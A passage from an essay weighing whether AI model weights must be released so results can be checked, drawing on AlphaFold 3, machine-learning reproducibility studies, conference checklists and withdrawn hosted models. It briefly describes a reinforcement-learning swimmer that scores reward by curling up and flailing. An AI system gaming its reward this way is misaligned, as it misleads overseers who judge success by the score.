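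Skipper told Retraction Watch that *Nature* weighs many factors in such decisions, including biosecurity, and works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. The biosecurity reason fits poorly with what the developers said. *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, reported that John Jumper, a senior author, had described consulting more than 50 experts and concluding that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risks. DeepMind's explanation was that the website balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story that Human Progress excerpted in *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

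A *Nature* editorial gave a different defence. It argued that private companies fund most of the world's research and leave much of it unpublished, so journals should work with them to bring it into peer review. The National Research Council considered this argument in 2003 and accepted that strict rules might keep some companies from publishing. But it doubted that looser rules would lead them to publish much more, since they would still keep their most valuable findings secret. It also rejected a compromise much like the AlphaFold website, under which anyone could view data online but could download only a limited amount at a time. Critics of the editorial in effect made Merton's point about universalism. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University, told Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that *Nature* seemed to expect code from academics but not from companies.

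AlQuraishi also explained why outsiders wanted the weights as well as the code. Researchers had spent years studying where AlphaFold 2 succeeded and failed, but could not study AlphaFold 3 the same way until DeepMind released its weights or someone reproduced the model. His group began trying to reproduce it from the pseudocode.

DeepMind quickly gave way and, once the letter had more than 500 signatures, promised to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code for non-commercial use. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that they could get the weights by submitting a form and waiting two or three days for approval. Only scientists with an academic affiliation qualified. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) then added a link to the code to the *Nature* paper.

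Even a full release of the main model would not let others reproduce every result. For PoseBusters, a benchmark of drug-like molecules, the authors used a separate version trained on no structures released after September 2019, two years before the main model's cut-off. For one comparison, they trained a copy of that version further. Repeating those tests exactly would require these additional weights.

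### Whether weights are data, materials or a result

Sharing rules treat data, materials and software differently, and weights have something in common with each. Like data, weights are a file of numbers that is easy to copy, but they record no observations. Like a cell line, they are expensive to create, easy to multiply, and useful for what the recipient can do with them. When a paper reports a particular model's accuracy, the model is what the paper announces, as the genome was in the kangaroo example. The 2003 report did not cover weights, but its rules imply an answer for each case.

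| If the weights count as | The author owes | On these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data central or integral to the paper | The complete weights | Free and online at publication |
| Materials | A copy to any researcher who asks | An agreement and a modest fee are acceptable; 60-day limit |
| Software that the paper announces | At least a copy that runs | The same for academics and companies |
| Background to the paper | A statement of what the author used | None |

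Whether an author owes other researchers the weights depends on the paper's claim. Classifying the weights as data or materials mostly affects the terms of sharing. If several models would have given the political scientist the same trend, the finding doesn't depend on the particular model, so the author doesn't owe its weights. The Google Health and AlphaFold 3 papers reported the accuracy of particular models, so their authors owed others a copy under either classification.

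Defenders of authors who withhold weights could answer that the real contribution was a method. For a paper about a new algorithm, the National Research Council accepts a description detailed enough for another specialist to reproduce the finding, and pseudocode together with public training data comes close to that. But retraining from a description produces different weights, which may be more or less accurate than the originals. Retraining can therefore show that the method works, but it doesn't verify the published scores. The Council also considered it substandard to give readers only enough detail to repeat the work when repeating it would be laborious.

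DeepMind's eventual release most resembles sharing a material. Approval takes two or three days, well within the 60-day limit. But the weights arrived six months after the paper and only for academics, a restriction the 2003 report rejects on the grounds that no clear line separates academic from commercial research.

Sharing on request also gives a reason to doubt premise 3. A researcher who receives the weights keeps a copy, so the access can outlast the developer's website. But the researcher first needs the developer's permission, and on the demanding reading of premise 1, a check should not depend on that. The 2003 rules address this by leaving authors almost no room to refuse, even when the person asking is a competitor or hopes to find a mistake. If developers followed those rules, a copy on request would serve most checkers about as well as a public download. TOP 2025 is stricter.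 It treats data, materials and code alike, so a journal that applied "Shared and Cited" to weights would expect a public copy in a repository whichever of the three it considered them to be, unless it granted an exception.

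## What caused the reproducibility failures in machine learning

Researchers have warned for years of a reproducibility crisis in machine learning. Most of the best-known studies of the crisis are older than ChatGPT, and the failures they describe mostly had causes other than missing weights, so they are not strong evidence for premise 2.

### Luck and weak comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested four popular training algorithms on simulated bodies that had to run, hop, walk or swim. Every training run begins with a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the chance events that follow.

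Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated runner called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average scores differed so much that a standard statistical test gave *p* = 0.0016. Researchers would normally take that as strong evidence that one algorithm was better than another, but both groups used the same one. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so this single split shows that such a result can happen, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers had also reported only their best few runs.

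The choice of code also mattered. Three public versions of one algorithm, run with the same settings, earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. A researcher who compared a new method with the worst of the three would have a baseline that was too easy to beat. Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, mattered too. Another algorithm averaged 2,201 with a small network and −1,180 with a larger one.

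Releasing weights would have done little about these failures. A reader could have used them to confirm that one trained program earned the reported reward. But the papers usually claimed that one algorithm beat another, and testing that means training with both algorithms many times, which requires the code. If the released weights came from the luckiest run, checking them would only have confirmed that run's unusually high score.

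Releasing the weights would have helped more with a different fault. In the swimming simulation, a program could earn a reward of about 130 by curling up and flailing, and the score alone looked like success. Anyone with the weights could have run the program and seen the flailing, although a video from the authors would also have shown it.

### Incomplete descriptions

Many papers left out information that other researchers needed to reproduce the results. In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) examined 400 papers from four meetings of two leading AI conferences between 2013 and 2016. The 325 papers that reported experiments documented, on average, about a quarter of the 16 items they were checked for, such as training data, hyperparameters and code. No paper documented all 16, and 49 percent shared data.

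*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports an attempt to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote new code for each paper without looking at the original code, and generally counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5 percent. Raff contrasted this with a reproducibility rate of 26 percent from Gundersen and Kjensmo's survey, but the two figures are not comparable because Gundersen and Kjensmo did not try to reproduce any results. They checked whether papers explicitly stated five items describing the method, and 26 percent is the average share stated, so a paper could score lower merely for not spelling out its research question.

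The best predictor of success was how clearly a paper explained its method. Raff reproduced all 45 papers that took only one reading to implement, but only 14 of the 75 that took six or more. The success rate was 72 percent for papers that specified their hyperparameters and 38 percent for those that did not. Raff also emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only 1 of the other 24. Raff did not record why attempts failed, but remembered unclear notation, missing steps and missing settings, and rarely suspected that a result was false. Raff made all the attempts, so someone with a different background might have succeeded with different papers.

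Whether a paper's code had been published made no significant difference to Raff's success in reproducing it, which is unsurprising because Raff never used the code. Published code helps a great deal when people do use it. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) fully or partly reproduced 86 percent of the articles that shared code and data, compared with 33 percent of those that shared only data. Badly documented or incomplete code did not lower the chance of success, but badly documented data did.

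In a 2020 talk, *MetaEval Keynote*, Gundersen listed the six most common causes of failure in the early results of a replication study, and a missing trained model was not among them. Four were gaps in the descriptions of the method, its implementation, the experiment and the hyperparameters. The other two were online data that did not match the data in the paper, and shared code that included the method but not the experiment.

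### How data leakage inflates a score

Researchers usually test a predictive model by training it on one part of their data, the training set, and measuring its accuracy on the rest, the test set. The test set should contain only cases the model has never seen. Data leakage gives the model information it would not have when making real predictions, often because the test set has influenced the training, and this makes the test score too high.

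Suppose a researcher has records of 40 patients, half of whom have a disease, showing which of 1,000 genes are active in each patient. None of the genes is related to the disease, so each gene's activity matches the diagnosis only by chance, in about 20 of the 40 patients.

1. The researcher searches the records of all 40 patients for the gene that matches the diagnosis most often. With 1,000 genes to choose from, the best one will match in about 30 patients by luck.
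2. The researcher then splits the patients at random into 20 for training and 20 for testing.
3. The model learns from the training patients that this gene predicts the disease. About 15 of the 20 test patients also fit the pattern, because the researcher used them to choose the gene.
4. The paper reports an accuracy of 75 percent. On new patients, the model is right half the time.

If the researcher had split the patients first and chosen a gene using only the training set, the best gene would have matched about 17 of the 20 training patients but only about 10 of the 20 test patients. The test would have correctly shown that the model had learned nothing useful.

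A sceptic who obtained the first model and ran it on the same 20 test patients would get 75 percent again. Running it on new patients would reveal that something was wrong, but the sceptic would need the code and data to find out what.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 papers in which researchers reported leakage in their own fields. Together, the 22 papers identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. In one, the same record appears in both the training and the test set. In another, the model's inputs include a clue that gives away the answer, such as whether a patient takes drugs for high blood pressure when the task is to predict high blood pressure.

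Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. They looked for papers that reported problems, so these totals are not failure rates. They also note that such a failure shows only that the evidence for a claim is inadequate, not that the claim is false.

### Predicting civil wars

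Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine-learning models did this much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search, of which 12 tested predictions of civil war on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better. After the errors were corrected, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and almost disappeared in the fourth.

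One of the four, by Muchlinski and colleagues, had reported an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case of war above a randomly chosen case of peace, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. According to the 2022 preprint of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper, over 95 percent of the values in the test set were missing, and Muchlinski and colleagues had filled them in with a program that had access to the training data and to whether war had broken out in each test case. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the outcomes the model was supposed to predict. Without this leak, the model's AUC fell to 0.64, slightly below the 0.68 of the best logistic regression.

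Two published critiques of the paper had missed this error, and it remained in the code that Muchlinski and colleagues revised in response. Two of the other three papers had a similar fault because they reused training data whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Kapoor and Narayanan needed the code and data to find the errors, and they say that nobody could have caught any of them by reading the papers. The trained model alone would not have been enough, because it would have scored about 0.94 again on the same filled-in test set.

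### What newer surveys find

The share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at each of five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences that Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*. The share had risen for several years before that, and they describe it as stuck between 40 and 50 percent. The share of papers with downloadable weights also fell, though less sharply.

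Sharing code does not guarantee that a result is sound or that others can reproduce it. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* notes that shared code may still lack the hyperparameters or the instructions for preparing the data. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet describe code that does not match the paper's description, and authors who train several models and report the one that happens to do best on the test set. They say companies often compromise by releasing the weights and the code to run a model, but not the code to train it. They think this makes it hardly possible to know how the model was trained or on what data.

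*ReproBridge* (2026) gives the best recent evidence on how often a missing model prevents reproduction. Of 742 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, singled out in 2026, 241 had public code and were not purely theoretical. The study drew 50 of these at random, then excluded six because code or other materials were unavailable, four because the experiments needed too much computing power, and four because they depended on access to closed models. It tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the remaining 36 papers and obtained compatible numbers for 70.3 percent. The other results either disagreed or came from experiments that the study could not complete.

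Closed models therefore ruled out 8 percent of the 50 papers sampled, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent. More papers failed for lack of code or other materials than because of closed models, even though the sample included only papers that supposedly had code.

### Which faults the weights would have exposed

| Cause of failure | Would the weights have exposed or cured it? | More direct remedy |
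|---|---|---|
| Missing code | In part: others could test the finished model, but not see how the authors trained or scored it | Training and evaluation code |
| Missing data | No | The data, or controlled access to it |
| Leakage | Exposed only by a test on new data; the old test set would give the same inflated score | Code and data |
| Weak baselines | No, unless the authors also released the baseline's weights, and even then others could not tell whether they had tuned it fairly | Baseline code and equal effort in tuning |
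| Unreported tuning | In part: others could confirm the score, but not train a similar model | All settings, and how the authors chose them |
| Random variation | No: one set of weights comes from one run | Scores from many runs |
| Missing model | Yes | The weights, or lasting access to the model |

Most of the documented failures fall in the first six rows, so the crisis is a more direct argument for sharing data, code and full results than for sharing weights. A developer who released a model's weights but kept the training data and evaluation code private would leave most of these faults hidden.

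Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet propose a check that would expose some of these faults without the weights. Authors would submit logs of their experiments, the model's outputs and the script that scores them, and a reviewer would rerun the script. When five experienced reviewers tried this, a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one between 45 minutes and an hour. The check would catch mistakes in scoring, but an author could forge the outputs. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet still consider it most reliable to publish the code, data and trained models together.

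The methods of the older studies also made missing models hard to detect. Gundersen and Kjensmo's 16 items did not include a trained model. Raff set out to rebuild each method from its description, and Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed only papers that shared complete code and data. In those years, most researchers could retrain a model themselves. Raff judged that 213 of the 255 papers needed only a desktop computer costing up to $2,000.

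### When retraining costs too much

Advocates of release can reply that weights matter more for reproducing results from large models. Anyone who has the data, code and settings can retrain a small model, so releasing its weights only saves time. Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large language model, so readers would need the trained model itself to test its reported scores, even if the developer described the training perfectly.

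Raff's results give this reply some support. Ten of the 255 papers needed a computer cluster, and Raff reproduced none of them despite having access to clusters. Raff suggested that either the cluster software was immature or the papers left out details of how their clusters were organised, but could not tell which. The sample is small, and none of the ten papers involved anything like today's language models. Raff also mentioned an early case of the problem advocates have in mind. In 2019 people were trying to reproduce OpenAI's results for its language model GPT-2, after the company had withheld information and data because of security concerns.

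Henderson and colleagues' experiment strengthens the reply. If changing the seed can change a model's performance so much, even a laboratory that could afford to retrain a large model would end up with a different one. The reply is therefore strongest for claims about the scores of particular models, such as those in the Google Health and AlphaFold 3 papers.

The reproducibility argument for releasing weights is weaker for claims about methods. A developer who can afford only one training run cannot tell how much of the result was luck, and releasing the weights from that run does not help. If other researchers had the code, they could learn more by testing the method many times on smaller models, although a method that works on small models may not work on large ones.

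Releasing the weights would not remove leakage either. Leakage also affects language models whose training data contained benchmark questions, and confirming it generally requires the training data. A suspicious drop in score on new questions of similar difficulty can suggest a leak, but researchers can run that test on a closed model too.

The cost of retraining is a good reason to accept premise 2 for claims about particular large models, but it does not show that those models must be downloadable, as premise 3 requires.

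## What conference checklists say about model weights

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference rules matter more to them than the journal policies described earlier. Since 2019 the organisers of several large conferences have made authors fill in checklists about what they have reported and shared. Under the most detailed of these, authors may let others check a result by releasing the trained model or by providing hosted access to it.

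### The NeurIPS programme

The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, started a reproducibility programme in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes its three parts: a policy on submitting code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers, and a compulsory checklist.

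If an accepted paper tested a new algorithm, the organisers expected its code by the final version but did not require it. People objected that data can be confidential and software proprietary, and that few researchers could afford to rerun the largest experiments. Pineau and colleagues answered the objection about expense by noting that other teams had rebuilt even AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and BERT, an early language model, within months. That answer has become less convincing as models have grown.

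In 2019, 74.4 percent of accepted papers came with code in their final version, compared with less than half the year before. The policy may not explain the whole increase, since ICML reached 67 percent that year under a different policy, which encouraged code and promised to consider it in decisions. Reviewers reported having the code in 5,298 reviews, looking at it in 2,255, and finding it useful in 1,315.

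Joelle Pineau launched the reproducibility challenge in 2018 at ICLR, another leading conference. Participants, many of them students doing a course project, set out to reproduce 173 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2019, or about 12 percent. The challenge is an official track at the 2026 NeurIPS meeting. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that reproductions earn little credit in a field that rewards novelty, so the organisers have gradually created better places to publish them. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the track as an experiment. The journal TMLR reviews and publishes the papers. The organisers strongly recommend that authors share their code but do not require it.

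### Question 4 and the ways to satisfy it

The NeurIPS checklist for 2026 has 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and can add a short justification. The conference publishes the answers with the paper.

Question 4 of the NeurIPS checklist concerns reproducibility. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". What authors must provide depends on what they claim. A paper about a new algorithm should explain how to reproduce it, and a paper about a new architecture should describe it fully. If the contribution is a new model, such as a large language model, other researchers should be able to either use it or rebuild it. A developer may restrict access to a closed model, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

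| What the developer offers | Accepted under question 4? | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Yes | Rerun the reported tests at any time, after saving a copy |
| A hosted model | Yes | Rerun the tests while the provider keeps the same model available |
| A hosted model for registered users | Yes | The same, if the developer accepts the checker's registration |
| Data, or instructions for assembling it, to rebuild the model | Yes | Train a similar model, at the checker's own expense |
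| None of these | No, unless the authors offer some other path | Read the paper |

Rebuilding is the weakest of these options for a large language model because it is expensive and does not test the published scores. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints a looser 2024 version of the question, in which authors had to say whether their paper disclosed all the information needed to reproduce its main results, regardless of whether they provided code and data. An author could answer "yes" if the paper gave a thorough description.

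The two *Nature* papers discussed earlier show how little question 4 requires. AlphaFold 3's website and pseudocode would probably have satisfied it, despite the limits critics complained about. Google Health's paper offered no access to the model, but it might also have passed if reviewers had thought the description complete enough for others to rebuild the model.

### Proprietary code and borrowed models

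Question 5 of the NeurIPS checklist asks whether authors have provided the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. NeurIPS encourages them to do so, but accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. Reviewers cannot reject a paper solely for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, answers "no". In its justification, it lists the materials it does provide, including a script for auditing the results, and concedes that these are no substitute for the experimental inputs.

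Many papers depend on a closed model that someone else built. In Question 12, NeurIPS tells authors to credit the creators of existing assets, including models, respect the licence and state which version they used. Its separate code guidelines allow code that depends on software that is not open or free, such as MATLAB or a commercial simulator, as long as the software does not contain the algorithm the paper claims as its contribution. The guidelines do not mention closed language models, but this exception seems to cover one that only labels newspaper articles. It does not cover a closed model that is itself the paper's contribution.

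The submission rules suit code better than large models. Authors can upload up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material for reviewers, which is enough for about 50 million weights at two bytes each. A model with 8 billion weights would need 160 times as much space. NeurIPS lets authors link to large datasets instead, but the guidelines don't offer a similar option for trained models.

### Safeguards and the Code of Ethics

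In question 11, NeurIPS asks authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse whether they have put safeguards in place, such as usage guidelines that users must accept or restrictions on access. Its example of a high-risk model is a pretrained language model. NeurIPS also says that many papers need no safeguards and that authors should make a good-faith effort. An author who posts a dangerous model's weights publicly without conditions would satisfy question 4 but do poorly on question 11. Offering hosted access, or giving the weights only to approved applicants, could satisfy both.

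The conference's Code of Ethics contains the same two expectations. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) calls for enough information to reproduce the results, which "can include" descriptions of the code, the code itself, data, model weights or a description of the computing resources. Weights are therefore one option among several. Another passage is closer to a demand, but it applies only to authors who have decided to release research artefacts. It says they should make accessible what others need to understand those artefacts, including weights, so that outsiders can scrutinise and audit the work. The handbook introduces both passages as proposals for reducing harm, alongside a recommendation for controlled use of high-risk models.

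### The rules in computational linguistics

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. Its shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, gives reviewers a list of common but weak criticisms. Under item H14, reviewers should request a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claims. ACL Rolling Review explains that such comparisons may mean little, because outsiders know so little about the model and it may have been trained on the test questions. It adds that many important questions require more openness than the "best" models offer.

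H14 is milder than the rule Anna Rogers proposed, which would never require a comparison with a closed model. H14 protects authors who prefer open models from unreasonable requests, but reviewers can still make reasonable ones and authors can still use any model. Releasing the weights without the training data would address only part of the concern behind H14.

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) encourages authors who need language models for their research to use open and ethically sourced ones. This recommendation appears in a section mostly about using AI to help write papers, and the policy sets no penalty for ignoring it.

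Rogers revised the ACL Rolling Review checklist in 2024. It includes models among the "scientific artifacts" that authors may use or create, and its questions cover whether authors have credited the creators, discussed the licence and documented the artefact. Another question covers the number of weights in each model, which authors who used a closed model often cannot supply. No question covers whether authors have released their model's weights. Reviewers check whether authors say if their code and data will be public, give a good reason if not, and make the terms for releasing a trained model clear. Reviewers do not have to run anything, so a good reproducibility score means only that the paper seems to provide enough to repeat the experiment.

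### Other conferences and the ACM badges

The organisers of ICML and EMNLP (an ACL conference) adapted the NeurIPS checklist in 2020, and AAAI, a general AI conference, began to require its own in 2021. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge noted in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) that four other conferences, including the computer-vision conference CVPR, provided a checklist but did not collect the answers. Such a checklist can remind authors to report something, but nobody can hold them to their answers.

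The Association for Computing Machinery also awards badges, some for results that another team has confirmed and others for artefacts that are "functional" or "reusable". For the artefact badges, volunteers check that the code is documented, complete and able to run. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that this shows the code can produce results, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. Authors can also decline the check without penalty, and at most venues it happens after acceptance.

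Badges may not increase sharing much either. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from a decade of leading security conferences. Only 40 percent of the papers came with artefacts, and 44 percent of those artefacts ran, so about 18 percent of the papers had working code. Introducing committees to evaluate artefacts produced no statistically significant improvement in how often authors shared artefacts or how often the artefacts worked.

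### What a "no" costs an author

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review punish authors more readily for failing to answer the checklist properly than for failing to share materials. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if the checklist is missing, but it calls a "no" with a proper justification perfectly acceptable and tells reviewers that it is typically not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review has much the same policy, but since December 2024 it has been able to reject papers without review for egregious misuse of the checklist, such as answering "yes" even to questions that do not apply.

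Reviewers can still lower a paper's score for poor reproducibility. NeurIPS's six-point scale lists "inadequate reproducibility" among the reasons for a score of 2 (reject), and the top score requires exceptionally strong reproducibility. A company that offered no access to its model could therefore lose points with some reviewers but not others. Violating the Code of Ethics can have harsher consequences, including loss of a paper's publication status. But the code lists weights only as one option, so authors who withhold them and provide other sufficient information have not violated it.

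### Whether the answers are accurate

Authors fill in the checklists themselves, and their answers are not always reliable. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they had included code with about 40 percent of submissions, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5 percent of those. The reviewers may have missed code in some of the rest. Magnusson and colleagues studied 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021 and found that 46 percent of authors said they had linked to their code. If those authors overstated as often as the NeurIPS authors appeared to, the true figure was about 33 percent.

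Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except that papers with "yes" to every question fell below the trend. They suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking. A perfect checklist didn't help, so reviewers seem to have judged the papers and not the ticks.

The organisers of EMNLP 2025 published the checklists of accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) found contradictions in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, or 15.5 percent. In a typical case, authors said they had used or created no artefacts and then said they had documented them. Of 2,074 justifications for answering "no", about 45 percent were empty or no longer than ten words.

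A short justification can be acceptable. NeurIPS's own example of an acceptable answer, "no because the code is proprietary", has six words, so Jinnath and Zhao would have counted it as inadequate. The 213 empty justifications are better evidence of carelessness, especially since all these papers had passed review. Authors answered "yes" more often to reproducibility questions about their experiments than to ethics questions about risks or human participants, and gave fuller reasons when they answered "no" to the reproducibility questions.

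Software can help with checking, but authors can manipulate its scores. In 2024 NeurIPS offered authors an assistant, built on GPT-4, that compared their checklist answers with their papers. Authors voluntarily submitted 234 papers to it. Goldberg and colleagues report that over 70 percent of the 78 authors who answered a survey afterwards said they would revise their paper or checklist. The most common complaint was that the assistant made mistakes. The assistant gave better scores when Goldberg and colleagues had an AI rewrite the justifications and add invented ones.

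Keita and Homan say a checklist verifies "intention, not execution", because someone who made up results can tick every box. They propose that conferences require a record of each experiment, made by a program the author does not control and signed by an independent service. They have built such a system, K-Veritas, which does not look at the training data. A company might accept it more readily than releasing a model. The signed record would show that the published numbers came from a real run, but it would not reveal data leakage in that run. Without the weights, readers also could not try the model on new questions.

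### Whether checklists change what authors do

The evidence that checklists improve research practice is weak. Magnusson and colleagues compared checklist answers for accepted papers with an earlier hand check of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, before the checklist existed. Authors reported 8 of 10 items more often with the checklist. But the later figures came from authors, who probably overstated what they reported, and reporting hardly changed over the following year. The comparison also cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in the field.

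Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the NeurIPS programme improved papers, and only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a submission. They do cite evidence from medicine that a reporting checklist called CONSORT made descriptions of clinical trials more complete. But a more complete description of a model does not give anyone the model itself to test.

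The NeurIPS checklist also did not prevent the 2025 decline in sharing that Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet found at five conferences, including NeurIPS. Authors had another reason to share, since papers with code received more than twice as many citations on average as those without, though better papers may be more likely to come with code.

### How far the rules support releasing weights

Advocates of release can cite the NeurIPS rules in support of premise 1, because the conference requires a way for other researchers to reproduce or verify a result. The rules do not support premise 3, because a hosted model satisfies question 4 as well as published weights do, and good instructions for building a new model may also satisfy it. The rules support premise 4 only in part, because they require a company to provide some way to check results when it submits a paper about its own model, but not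 when other people use its model in their papers.

The most serious omission is that NeurIPS sets no expectation for how long a hosted model should stay available. It encourages authors to put datasets in repositories that preserve them for the long term, and its reproducibility track recommends a permanent archive for code, but a developer could apparently withdraw a hosted model a month after the conference without breaking the rule. NeurIPS could fix this without requiring weights, for example by asking developers to keep a snapshot available for a stated number of years. Releasing the weights would be the simplest way to comply, but developers who objected to release could keep the snapshot available instead.

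Advocates can reply that scientific norms can be stricter than a conference's rules, which are only the minimum its organisers think they can ask of thousands of authors. Merton's norms were never written down as rules, and Pineau and colleagues acknowledged that they were not necessarily aiming for every author to share code. The reply is fair, but advocates still have to show that checking results requires downloadable weights, because they cannot point to a NeurIPS or ACL rule that requires their release.

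## What is lost when a study's closed model changes or disappears

NeurIPS lets a developer satisfy its reproducibility rule with a hosted model, but does not say how long the model must stay available. OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in 2023, which advocates of open models still cite, showed how quickly a hosted model can become unavailable.

### The withdrawal of Codex

Codex, a model OpenAI trained specifically to write computer code, appeared in August 2021 and powered GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, outsiders could use Codex in a free, limited beta. On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday and told users to switch to GPT-3.5.

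Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who compiled the list of papers affected by data leakage, searched the preprint server arXiv for computer-science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts and found 96. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, they said this was probably an undercount because it left out unfinished papers and those posted elsewhere. But a paper can mention a model in its abstract without depending on it, so some of the 96 may not have been affected.

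After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan found the offer opaque. Applicants had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided whom to approve without explaining who counted as a researcher or how long applicants would wait. Access would last only "for a limited period of time".

That period seems to have been about nine months. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives two shutdown dates for the main Codex model, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024. The researchers' access probably ended on the second date.

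### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A provider can also change a model while keeping its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In their best-known test, they asked each model whether a number was prime and told it to think step by step. In the first version of the paper, which used 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described this result as a complete reversal.

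The test's 500 numbers were all prime, so the right answer was always "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tried the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number in both sets prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the four models looked for divisors. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that OpenAI's additional training had changed how the models guessed, and that the test gave no evidence of a lost ability.

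Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version of the paper. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of the 1,000 numbers composite, which explains why it got about half of them right. The March version's 84 percent is weak evidence of skill, because most of the new numbers were easy. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84 percent. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but they also found that it had wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

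A result can become hard to reproduce whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behavior. The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Any study that relied on that instruction could have produced different results in June. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such changes make it hard to do reproducible research with hosted models.

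Narayanan and Kapoor could see that the models were skipping the divisions because Chen and colleagues had published their prompts and the models' responses. To test composite numbers, they also needed the snapshots themselves, which OpenAI still offered at the time. OpenAI has since shut down the March version of GPT-4 and both versions of GPT-3.5, and it set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the June version of GPT-4. A critic who thought of the same objection today could still read the old answers but could not test new numbers on the retired models.

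### Labels that vary from month to month

In *Replication for Language Models*, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe it, Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling gave the same model the same labelling tasks over several months. The labels varied substantially, enough to affect the estimates that social scientists would calculate from them and whether those estimates were statistically significant. The paper was under review in September 2025, according to Palmer's CV (2025).

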